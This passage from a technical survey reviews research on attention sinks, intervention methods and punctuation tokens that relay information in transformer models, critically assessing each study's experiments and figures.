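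They propose two diagnostics. One is the length of the sink's value vector divided by the average length of the others in the same head. They count a sink as no-op-like if this ratio is at most 0.2 and as broadcast-like if it is at least 0.5. The other is the stable rank of the matrix $U$ whose rows are the head's outputs at each position:

$$\operatorname{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

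where $\sigma_1$ is the largest of the singular values $\sigma_k$. The stable rank is 1 if every position receives a multiple of the same vector, and it is higher if positions receive vectors in different directions. A broadcast should have a stable rank close to 1.

Fesser and colleagues prove that if a sink takes nearly all the weight and its value is not small, the outputs must be close to multiples of that value. The stable rank therefore adds little information beyond the length ratio, and they use only the ratio when counting sinks in trained models.

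However, this ratio can miss suppression. In the Paris example, the newline's value vector is less than 4% as long as the average of the other two, even in the version where its contribution is −32%. That newline counts as no-op-like by this ratio, although it shortens the head's output by about a quarter. A sink with a small value vector can still suppress the head's output if the words receive little weight, because their combined vector is then short too.

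Fesser and colleagues first checked the distinction in small models trained for each purpose. In the no-op model, queries that needed no update gave 99.3% of their attention to a dedicated token, and the other queries gave it 1.2%. The token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens. Setting this vector to zero left the error at 0.019, while replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector raised the error to 0.500. The attention could therefore have carried a large update, but the token's value vector was so small that it contributed almost nothing.

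The two-layer broadcast model had to add a transformed copy of one chosen token to every position. Both layers gave that token over 90% of their attention. When the researchers replaced that token's value in the second layer with the chosen token's value from another input, the outputs changed to match the correct answer for the other input, and the error relative to that answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23.

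The same replacement in the first layer hardly changed that error (1.91 to 1.87), although setting the value to zero there did great damage. So even in a model built around broadcasting, heavy attention to a token with a substantial value did not always transmit the content the task required.

### The diagnostics in trained vision models

The trained models in this study are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as tokens. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length, while those in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank near 1.

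Interventions in trained vision models confirmed the difference. For no-op-like sinks, setting the value to zero barely changed the final patch representations, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value changed them much more. For broadcast-like sinks, setting the value to zero had a large effect. Replacing it with a sink value from another image had a much smaller effect, so these sinks broadcast largely the same information for every image.

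A long value vector at the newline in the shed prompt would therefore rule out a no-op, but it wouldn't show that the newline delivers "shed". Comparing the newline's value vectors across sentences would show whether they change with the text, and swapping in the vector from another sentence would show whether the answer depends on it.

The number of sinks of each kind depends on how strictly we define a sink. Fesser and colleagues trained a vision model with and without gated attention and counted a sink wherever at least 90% of queries put at least half their attention on the same token. Gating reduced no-op-like sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 per image and raised broadcast-like sinks from 0.09 to 3.80.

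When they required every query to meet the threshold, the model without gating had only 0.02 no-op-like sinks per image, so gating had almost none to remove. Broadcast-like sinks still increased with gating, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image. The comparison uses a single training run for each model.

### Sinks with substantial values in language models

Vision transformers let every patch attend to every other and do not predict a next token, so these results may not carry over to decoders. Some evidence suggests that language models also contain both kinds of sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the only "computationally active" sinks are those with long value vectors that can dominate the output at many positions.

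*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies models that handle several kinds of input. It treats the sink's value as a bias that the head adds at every position. Rotating the head outputs at other positions toward that value, without changing their length, improved performance. This is only indirect evidence that the sink's direction is useful to the model, because the intervention adds the direction where it was weak and does not remove it where it was strong.

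Models that combine images and text show more clearly that a sink's value vector cannot be assumed to be small. Zhang and colleagues tested whether value vector length could identify image sinks in seven such models. The chance that a sink had a shorter value vector than another image token was 72% on average, but only 8% in the worst case.

The method was unreliable in the Gemma-4 models. Most of their layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and the usual text sink is outside that window when the model processes the question. Image tokens act as the sink in those layers instead, but their values are of ordinary size. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, between a third and half of the question's attention in those layers moved back to the text.

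In a decoder, positions with massive activations have nearly identical states after normalisation. A head that attends to a full stop with a massive activation should therefore write nearly the same thing as when it attends to the first token, where Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured the opposing geometry. This inference does not extend to an ordinary newline without a massive activation.

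## What interventions show about attention and causal importance

Perplexity rose when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They could also have hidden the token from later positions, deleted it from the text, or switched off the heads that attend to it. These interventions change different things, and a token that is essential under one can be irrelevant under another.

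### What each intervention changes

The head in the "Paris" example gives 0.90 of its attention weight to a newline, 0.06 to "Paris" and 0.04 to "capital". The table shows how four interventions would change its output.

| Intervention | Effect on the head | Output length |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.25 |
| Set the newline's value to zero | The newline keeps its weight but adds nothing | 0.26 |
| Mask the newline and renormalise | The words' weights rise to 0.60 and 0.40 | 2.61 |
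| Add 1 to the newline's score | The newline's weight rises to 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Ablate the head | The whole output disappears | 0 |

Zeroing the newline's value vector hardly changes the length of the head's output. Masking the newline removes its value too, but also redistributes its attention weight to the two words. In general, masking a token with weight $a$ multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-a)$, which is 5 for a weight of 0.80 and 100 for a weight of 0.99. The newline's weight therefore matters to this head, although its content hardly does.

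Comparing the effects of masking a token and zeroing its value can separate these roles in a real model. If masking harms the predictions and zeroing does not, the model needs the token to take up attention weight. But some of the harm may come from unfamiliar input, since later layers may never have received such a long vector from this head in a similar context.

Two other interventions have no fixed effect on the head. Deleting the newline from the text makes the model recompute every later hidden state, so any change in the answer may not come through this head. Patching replaces the newline's hidden state with the state from another prompt, such as one about Rome. If the answer changes to match the other prompt, the state held information that the model uses. If the answer doesn't change, the state may be the same in both prompts, or the model may get the answer elsewhere. A patched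 state also produces a new key, so the attention weight can change along with the value.

Ablating a head tests the effect of the whole head, not of any one token. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that replacing a head's output with its average is less likely to create unusual activations than setting it to zero. They also describe a problem with every kind of removal. If two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, and only removing both shows that the job matters.

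### The dispute of 2019

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions predates today's large decoders. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied models for classification, question answering and natural language inference. Most read the text with a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word, and then applied a single attention step to the hidden states. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction.

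Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of word importance averaged 0.37, and the correlation between attention and the effect of leaving out each word was about 0.30. In most of the datasets, these two measures correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention.

In one negative review, the attention map made "waste" look largely responsible for the prediction. Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction unchanged. Shuffling the review's weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. Diabetes detection in hospital records was an exception. A few words in those records are strong evidence of the disease, and moving attention away from them changed the positive predictions considerably.

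Their explanation relies on the difference between a token and the hidden state at its position. A recurrent network can carry information about "waste" to the position of "was". In their models, the prediction has the form

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j h_j\Big)$$

where $h_j$ are the hidden states, $\alpha_j$ are the attention weights, $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the output function. If $\theta \cdot h_j$ has the same value $c$ at every position, the prediction is $\sigma(c)$ whatever the weights are. Models that processed each word separately fit this explanation, since their correlation with the gradient measure on film reviews was about 0.65.

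Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a classifier's highest attention weight to zero and renormalised the rest. The decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases. Whether the decision changes is a coarse measure, because the probability of the chosen class can fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing it. Serrano and Smith called their results for single weights "tentatively positive" overall.

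In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights were chosen independently of the parameters that compute attention. The trained model might never produce such weights, and Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that they might be unlikely under the model's attention module.

A stricter test trains a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the alternative attention distributions performed less reliably than the learned ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that such training produced different attention for classification but not for question answering or inference.

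These findings are compatible. Several attention maps can lead to the same prediction, so one map is not enough to identify the prediction's cause. But this does not make the learned attention weights arbitrary, especially in tasks where the model has to find a particular fact.

The correlations from 2019 are weak evidence about today's decoders. The older models had one attention step just before the output, which averaged the hidden states directly. A transformer head has a separate value matrix, which makes it easier to give a position nearly all the weight and copy almost nothing from it. Changing the attention weights in an early layer also changes the queries, keys and values in later layers. The argument about mixed hidden states applies even more strongly to transformers, because every attention layer mixes the positions again.

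### Removing the first tokens from memory

When a decoder generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and keeping only the most recent tokens limits its size. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that predictions deteriorate as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. They tested Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a 1,024-token cache.

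| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Most recent 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and most recent 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines instead of the first 4, and most recent 1,020 | 5.60 |

This is the clearest case of tokens mattering regardless of their content. Four newlines restore almost all of the model's performance, even though they contain nothing about the book. Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax denominator. The first tokens receive much of the attention, so removing them shrinks the denominator and greatly increases the weights of the other tokens, as masking does in the "Paris" example.

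Another comparison supports this. When a model reprocesses the most recent tokens from scratch at every step instead of using a cache, its perplexity is nearly the same as with the first four tokens kept, even though it has no access to the opening of the book. The first token in the window has nothing before it, and Li and colleagues showed that cutting a token off from earlier text can turn it into a sink.

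The four newlines were at the start of the text, so the experiment does not show that a newline in the middle could have the same effect. The size of the effect also varies between models. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books while keeping different numbers of initial tokens. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

| Model | None kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
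|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

Falcon and Pythia perform worse without their first tokens but do not collapse. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models generally use several first tokens as attention sinks, but in this table only Llama-2-7B gains clearly from keeping more than one. They suggest that models spread the sink over several tokens when training texts do not always begin with the same token. Llama-2's developers added start markers before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token.

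One experiment compared models of 160 million parameters. A standard model needed its first two tokens in the cache to reach a perplexity of 18.05. A model trained with the same learned token at the start of every text, as a dedicated attention sink, needed only that token to reach 18.01. Removing the learned token raised perplexity to 1,235, while removing the standard model's first tokens raised it to only 27.87. The dedicated sink made the model much more dependent on one position.

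A third model had a constant 1 added to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to an extra token whose key and value are zero. It still relied on the first tokens, and its perplexity without them was 29,214. Gu and colleagues removed the first-token sink completely with a learned key. The learned key may have worked because it can score higher than the text tokens' keys, while a key of zero always scores zero.

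The collapse also makes answers less accurate. Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.29% of easy science questions correctly when it received them one at a time. When the questions formed one long stream and the cache held only recent tokens, accuracy fell to 0.12%. Keeping the first four tokens in the cache as well raised it to 91.37%, though the model still could not use any other text that had left the cache.

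A method that keeps the most attended tokens will therefore keep the sinks, which is the right choice for these models. But its success is not evidence that the tokens it keeps contain useful information.

### Replacing, inserting and favouring function tokens

Dangal and Shakya tested whether function tokens help a model retain context over the length of a clause. In their account, each function token gathers information from nearby text, and together these tokens form a chain that passes it on. The researchers used English Wikipedia text and small base models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters.

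One experiment tested how well a model predicted a content word after all the function tokens of one type (articles, prepositions or punctuation marks) within a given distance before it were replaced with newlines. The control replaced the same number of random content tokens instead. The table gives the average change in the predicted word's probability and, in brackets, the number of distances at which replacing the function tokens lowered that probability more than the control did.

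| Tokens replaced | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | −0.022 (7 of 20) | −0.020 (8 of 21) | −0.054 (2 of 21) |
| Prepositions | −0.028 (7 of 20) | −0.012 (0 of 21) | −0.088 (16 of 21) |
| Punctuation | −0.009 (0 of 20) | −0.009 (1 of 21) | −0.026 (0 of 21) |

Only prepositions in OPT-1.3B mattered more than content tokens at most distances. Replacing prepositions within 50 tokens of the target lowered the target's probability by 0.094, compared with 0.063 for the control. Estimates differed by up to a factor of two between runs, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

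The experiment is weak evidence for or against the causal importance of punctuation. A newline is also a formatting token, so it may do whatever the full stop it replaced did. The control replaces content tokens, which removes facts the model may need, so punctuation could matter and still have a smaller effect than the control.

Dangal and Shakya next inserted commas. Their most effective rule placed a comma between adjacent content words, and the control inserted random content tokens at random positions. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the target's probability by 0.007 and the random tokens lowered it by 0.029. (The paper's results table labels negative changes as improvements, but the comparison makes sense only if they are losses.) The commas therefore harmed GPT-2's predictions less than random words did, which is unsurprising because a stray comma adds less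 misleading content than a stray noun.

They attribute this rule's advantage over regularly spaced commas to its alignment with clause boundaries. But two adjacent content words often belong to the same phrase, as in "garden shed", so the rule identifies clause boundaries only roughly.

In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the commas moved the target word up 3,294 places in the model's ranking at a distance of 50, compared with 280 for the control. A word can rise that far only if the model had given it a very low probability, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary predictions. The significance tests also compare the commas with no change rather than with the control.

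### Adding attention to function tokens

Dangal and Shakya's main causal test changed attention directly. They added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function token, in all heads and layers:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + \delta f_j)}{\sum_{n \le i}\exp(s_{in} + \delta f_n)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the original score, and $f_j$ is 1 for a function token and 0 otherwise. They report that setting $\delta = 2$ raised attention to function tokens five positions back by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The effects below are in percentage points, and positive numbers are improvements. Each seed is a run with a different random sample.

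| Model | Seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement (best result +0.33) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +1.6 on average at 10 to 30 tokens, −0.3 at 40 to 90 |

Across all distances, the net effect in OPT-1.3B was close to zero. The harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B is doubtful because there were only two seeds and because the largest loss occurred with $\delta = 0.1$, which raises a function token's odds by only about a tenth.

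Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain, not through the attention they receive. This, they argue, is why inserting commas appeared to help but adding a bias to increase attention to function tokens did not. In their account, a new comma gives the model another position at which to compute something, whereas the bias only directs attention to states that are already fixed. But they applied the bias in every layer, so it also changed what the function tokens gathered from earlier text, and therefore changed their states above the first layer.

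The lack of improvement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Training adjusts attention to reduce prediction error, so if giving all function tokens slightly more weight reliably helped, training would probably have given them that weight already. A small, uniform increase should therefore help little, even in a model that depends heavily on these tokens. Masking them would better test whether the existing attention to them matters.

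The size of the shift is also uncertain. If function tokens held 40% of a head's attention weight, a bias of 2 would raise their share to 83%, far more than the measured increase. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift only at a distance of 5 tokens, and they acknowledge that the bias may have moved less attention at 40 to 90 tokens. The starting value they report for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, equals the paper's average for all tokens at a distance of 5, so the measurement may not isolate function tokens. They also report the effects as changes in "degradation", which the paper formally defines only as the fall in attention with distance, so it is unclear how far the results measure the quality of predictions.

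A retrieval test does not support the broader claim that attention is a poor guide to performance. In the test, the models had to rank the correct name above three others mentioned in the same text.

| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Correct at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

The model whose attention falls least performs best, although Dangal and Shakya describe the gap between LLaMA and OPT as the opposite of what the attention figures predict. Three models are too few to establish a relationship between attention and performance, but these results are not evidence against one. Dangal and Shakya may still be right to warn about discarding tokens that receive little attention, but none of the experiments removed tokens from a cache.

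### Attention and the importance of heads

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a word with cases where it failed. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both, and average attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. These are averages over all heads, so a few heads could still differ between the two cases.

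Khan, Akhil P and Shaik compared attention with causal importance head by head in *Deneb-Vritra* (2026). Their model, Laya, is an encoder with 28 layers of 16 heads that chooses between answer options. A marker token precedes each option's name and description, and the model scores the option from the state at that marker. Because they measured attention from the markers to the names, their comparison tests whether attention is evidence of causal importance in general, not what attention to formatting tokens does.

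To see whether a fine-tuned version of Laya relied on names or descriptions, the researchers moved each name to another option's description. The model chose the option with the correct name on 66.9% of 320 altered questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own name in layers 14 to 17 cut this to 16.2%. With the same attention blocked, accuracy on the original questions stayed at 90%, because the descriptions pointed to the same answers as the names. Testing only the original questions would have suggested that the model did not use the names.

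Khan and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 448 heads with its average and measured how much the model's preference for the name fell. This drop was almost unrelated to how much the head attended to names, with a rank correlation of 0.01. For groups of four consecutive layers, however, attention correlated at 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention.

The contrast between heads and layers is less clear than these numbers make it look. The 13 groups of layers overlap, so they provide fewer than 13 independent data points. The interventions also differ, because blocking removes only the attention from markers to names, while ablating a head removes everything it does at every position. A head that attends strongly to names could therefore have a large or small ablation effect because of what else it does.

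Redundancy probably explains part of the result. If many heads copy the same name to a marker, any one of them can attend strongly and still be dispensable. The most important head accounted for only 8.8 percentage points, and ablating the ten most important heads lowered the rate on a separate set of questions from 75.0% to 66.9%. Ablating 80 heads lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy on the original questions also fell to 41.9%, so these heads evidently had other functions too.

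Another version of Laya, trained partly on questions with altered names, shows how one source of information can hide another. It followed the name on only 11.2% of altered questions, and blocking attention to the names reduced this to 4.7%. Blocking attention to the descriptions instead raised the figure to 55.9%. The model had still been using the names, but blocking them had little effect because the descriptions outweighed them.

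Patching showed that the names reached the markers mostly between layers 12 and 16. The researchers ran an altered question through the first fine-tuned version and copied in the marker states from the original question. On the question types they used to select components, this restored 4% of the correct option's lost lead at layer 12 and 90% at layer 16. Blocking and patching point to the same layers, which is stronger evidence than either result alone because the two methods disturb the model in different ways.

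### Weights over layers

Attention weights can also run over layers instead of tokens. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied a 0.6-billion-parameter model that uses a softmax to mix the original embedding, summaries of earlier blocks of layers, and the current block, instead of simply adding up the outputs of its layers. For each source, Javadov set the weight to zero, renormalised the other weights and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

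| Source | Weight before attention | Drop | Weight before feed-forward | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Latest completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

Before feed-forward layers, the embedding receives less than half the weight of the current block, but removing the embedding does five times as much damage. Nearly all of this damage comes from the early layers. The latest completed block receives between 8% and 10% of the weight, and removing it has almost no effect. Javadov notes that this block may still hold useful information, because other sources may replace it once the weights are renormalised.

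Part of the mismatch may come from how the attention weights were measured. They were averaged at the final token of correctly answered questions, whereas the ablation was not limited to that token. The task was also artificial, with 200 lists of keys and values, and the model chose the right answer out of four only 54% of the time.

Weights can look meaningful even when they are not learned. As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary model into the same software and set the weights by a fixed rule, which gave the current block an average of 84% of the total weight. Removing that block did great damage, as its weight would suggest. But the rule ignored the input, so the weights could not show how the model had handled a particular question.

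### When the attention pattern is the cause

Changing attention weights alone can sometimes give a model a new ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. At the same time, some heads changed from nearly uniform attention to clear patterns.

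Baherwani and colleagues ran the earlier checkpoint with the later one's attention weights and left its parameters unchanged. Replacing the attention weights in the 16 heads that had the largest effects recovered most of the later model's performance, so the earlier model could already process the information once attention delivered it. No single head was enough, because the repetition task needed both a head that attends to the previous token and one that finds the matching place earlier in the text. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so other prompts may require more.

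This experiment changed attention much more specifically than Dangal and Shakya did, giving each head a pattern that training had produced for it rather than a general push toward one class of tokens. The patterns also directed attention to positions whose hidden states already held what the model needed. Making a head attend more to a newline could help in the same way only if the newline's hidden state held information relevant to the answer.

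## Punctuation and separators that store information about earlier text

In some models, punctuation does hold information that later tokens need. For the newline in the shed prompt to pass "shed" to the colon, three things must be true:

1. The newline's hidden state holds information from the earlier text.
2. Heads at later positions read that information there.
3. The answer changes when the information changes.

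A formatting token that meets all three conditions is a relay token. Patching can test all three at once, whereas training a classifier to recover "shed" from the newline's state would test only the first.

An attention sink need not store anything about the text, and a relay token need not receive most of the attention.

### Sentiment at commas

The best early evidence for relay tokens comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023). The researchers gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to complete a sentence about how one of them feels, and the researchers measured the gap between its scores for "excited" and "nervous".

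Several heads attended mainly to the comma after the relevant character's preference ("John hates parties,") and less to the words before it. This was still true after the researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector. To find out what information the heads were using, they replaced value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept all attention weights fixed because the model could otherwise have attended less to the altered commas.

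| Value vectors replaced | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including the commas | −75% |
| Words only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

With the attention weights fixed, a comma can influence later positions only through its value vectors. About half of the information the model used from these phrases therefore came from the commas, which meet all three conditions for a relay token. The experiment measures how information travels in a normal run, so it does not show how well the model would perform without the commas, when it might attend to the words instead.

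Distance seems to matter. In another version of the stories, each preference ended with a full stop, followed by irrelevant text, for example about the character's hat. The researchers replaced the full stops' values and, separately, the words' values, then compared the effects.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops divided by effect of words |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
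| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The ratio could rise because the full stops matter more or because the words matter less. It also starts much lower than the ratio of close to 1 for commas in the first experiment, so how much information a punctuation mark relays may depend on the mark or on the structure of the sentence.

Tigges and colleagues then tested Pythia-2.8B on real film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Sentiment corresponds roughly to a single direction in the model's hidden states. Removing that direction from every token lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing it only from commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a drop. Removing it from every token changed the gap between the scores for "Positive" and "Negative" by 71%, while removing it only from commas changed the gap by 18%, about a quarter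 as much. Removing random directions changed either measure by less than 1%.

Replacing each comma's entire state with the average comma state caused a loss of 19 points, almost the same as removing sentiment alone. This is strong evidence that the model uses sentiment information stored at commas, because an average comma still receives attention and marks a boundary, and lacks only the information specific to the review.

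These models also collect sentiment at tokens other than punctuation. In GPT-2 small, attention heads wrote it to the second occurrence of the noun "movie", and in Pythia they also wrote it to a character's repeated name and to the verb "feels". A comma may be useful mainly because it comes after the phrase, when all the relevant words are visible. Sentiment is also easy to store because one number is nearly enough, whereas a full stop that relayed the location of a key would have to hold more information.

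### Full stops in a reasoning task

Chauhan and colleagues tested whether punctuation relays facts. They used RuleTaker, a synthetic dataset with prompts such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", answered true, false or unknown. After each layer, they set the hidden states at full stops and question marks to zero to see whether the model needed them. They also zeroed the states at all other tokens to see whether punctuation alone was enough.

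| Model | Layers where punctuation alone was enough | Layers where it was both enough and necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion parameters | First and last | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

The GPT-2 result depends mostly on the question mark. In the last five layers, keeping only the question mark preserved accuracy, and zeroing only it destroyed accuracy. But the question mark is the last token of the example prompt, so if GPT-2 takes its answer from that position, the late layers must have the answer there whether or not punctuation is special.

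The full stops are better candidates for relay tokens. GPT-2 needed them in layers 0 to 4, although they were not enough by themselves. However, zeroing a full stop's state also removes anything constant that the model relies on, such as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, so a model can need that state even if it is the same after every sentence.

Chauhan and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by swapping states between prompts. For example, they replaced the state at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the state at the full stop after "Ben is purple" and asked "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, the answer matched the inserted sentence about 60% of the time when they swapped the states at layer 4, and about 20% of the time at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 but was negligible in Gemma.

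Exchanging the words of the first sentence while leaving the full stop alone had a strong effect in the earliest layers. The effect then fell sharply, and in GPT-2 it finished falling at layer 4. We would expect this timing if information moves from the words to the full stop in the first few layers and later positions then copy it from there. This result is the study's best evidence for relay tokens, and it applies to two of the three models.

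All three models had been fine-tuned on RuleTaker, where they reached 93% to 96% accuracy. The researchers updated all of GPT-2's parameters but trained only small added matrices in the other two. GPT-2's heavier reliance on punctuation might come from this fine-tuning, since extensive training on short sentences that end in full stops could have taught it to collect information at the full stops. Chauhan and colleagues instead suggest that the difference comes from the length of the models' context windows, or from Gemma having learned from a larger model's outputs. These explanations cannot be separated using one task and three models that differ in many ways.

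### How much text one token's state contains

Sentiment and the facts in RuleTaker are small pieces of information chosen in advance. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, asked how much of the whole preceding text they could recover from a single token. They combined the token's hidden states from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The score is the reconstruction loss:

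$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the combined vector for token $i$, and $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it. A lower loss means more of the text is recoverable.

In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners (such as "the") and punctuation had the lowest average loss on Wikipedia articles, while nouns had some of the highest. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models may use determiners and punctuation to aggregate memory or overall meaning.

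A simpler explanation is that the model has to predict the next token at every position. After a full stop, that prediction depends on the topic of the whole passage, and after "the", it depends on which nouns would fit. The states at these positions must therefore contain a lot of context even if no later head reads it. The reconstruction experiment supports the first condition for a relay token but does not test the other two.

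States with more recoverable text also tended to change more linearly from one layer to the next. This might suggest these positions hold information without processing it much, but the correlation ranged from 0.56 in Gemma-2-9B to only 0.05 in Llama-3-8B.

### What deleting punctuation shows

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the" and "and") from test questions. The table shows percent accuracy on BABILong, where the model must find facts scattered through about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The last column shows accuracy when GPT-4o deleted only the words and marks it classified as unnecessary to the meaning.

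| Model | Original | No punctuation | No stop words | Neither | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with much shorter inputs, deleting punctuation lowered scores by only 0.7 to 1.4 points, while deleting stop words lowered them by 3.0 to 6.5 points.

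These losses fit the idea that punctuation stores context, but they would also occur if it stored nothing. Without punctuation, the shed prompt becomes "The key is in the shed Where is the key Answer". Training data contains little text like this. The model has to infer where the first sentence ends, and every token after a deleted mark moves to an earlier position. GPT-4o's deletions are meant to preserve the meaning, but the resulting text is still unusual.

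Two details suggest that storage is not the main cause. Mistral and Qwen did slightly worse after GPT-4o's selective deletions than after all punctuation and stop words were removed, although selective deletion should leave more storage positions in place. Deleting articles left Llama-3-8B's BABILong score unchanged, even though determiners were among the tokens from which the most context could be recovered. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. A better test would leave each full stop in the text and replace its state with an average one, as Tigges and colleagues did with commas.

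### Catch, tag and release

A formatting token can also help a model keep track of earlier text without storing any of it. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that an attention sink "catches" the attention of a group of tokens, and the head then "tags" them by adding the same vector to each one's residual stream. The tagged tokens are "released" into later layers, where a head can use the tag to find the group again.

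They illustrate this with a small task in which a model receives numbers separated by one [SEP] token and must average the numbers after it. Each token has a vector of two coordinates, one for the number and one for the tag:

$$e_{\text{number}} = (x, -1), \qquad e_{\text{SEP}} = (0, -s)$$

where $s$ is large. Suppose the input is 0.7, 0.3, [SEP], 0.2, 0.4 and $s$ is 10.

1. In the first layer, a later number's score for [SEP] is the dot product of their vectors, which is 10. Its scores for the numbers are all below 1.3, so [SEP] receives more than 99.9% of its attention.
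2. The value vector at [SEP] is (0, 10). Adding it changes the tag coordinates of 0.2 and 0.4 from −1 to about 9. The numbers before [SEP] cannot attend to it, and their tag coordinates become 0, as does that of [SEP] itself.
3. In the second layer, the final token scores other tokens by their tags. The tagged numbers score about 81 and the rest score 0, so 0.2 and 0.4 each receive about half of the attention. The head reads their first coordinates and outputs 0.299, close to the correct average of 0.3.

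The [SEP] token in this model is essential, but it is not a relay token, because its value vector is the same whatever numbers come before it. Later layers can use the tag only to identify which tokens come after the separator, and that information comes from the attention pattern. [SEP] is not a no-op either, because its value vector is large. It resembles the broadcast sinks that Fesser and colleagues describe, except that it reaches only part of the sequence.

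The paper's theorem shows that a model with certain parameters can compute the average this way as $s$ grows. According to the abstract, tasks like averaging require the mechanism, but the theorem does not rule out other solutions. The version published at NeurIPS 2025, *Attention Sinks*, claims only that the mechanism can solve such a problem and that it emerges through training.

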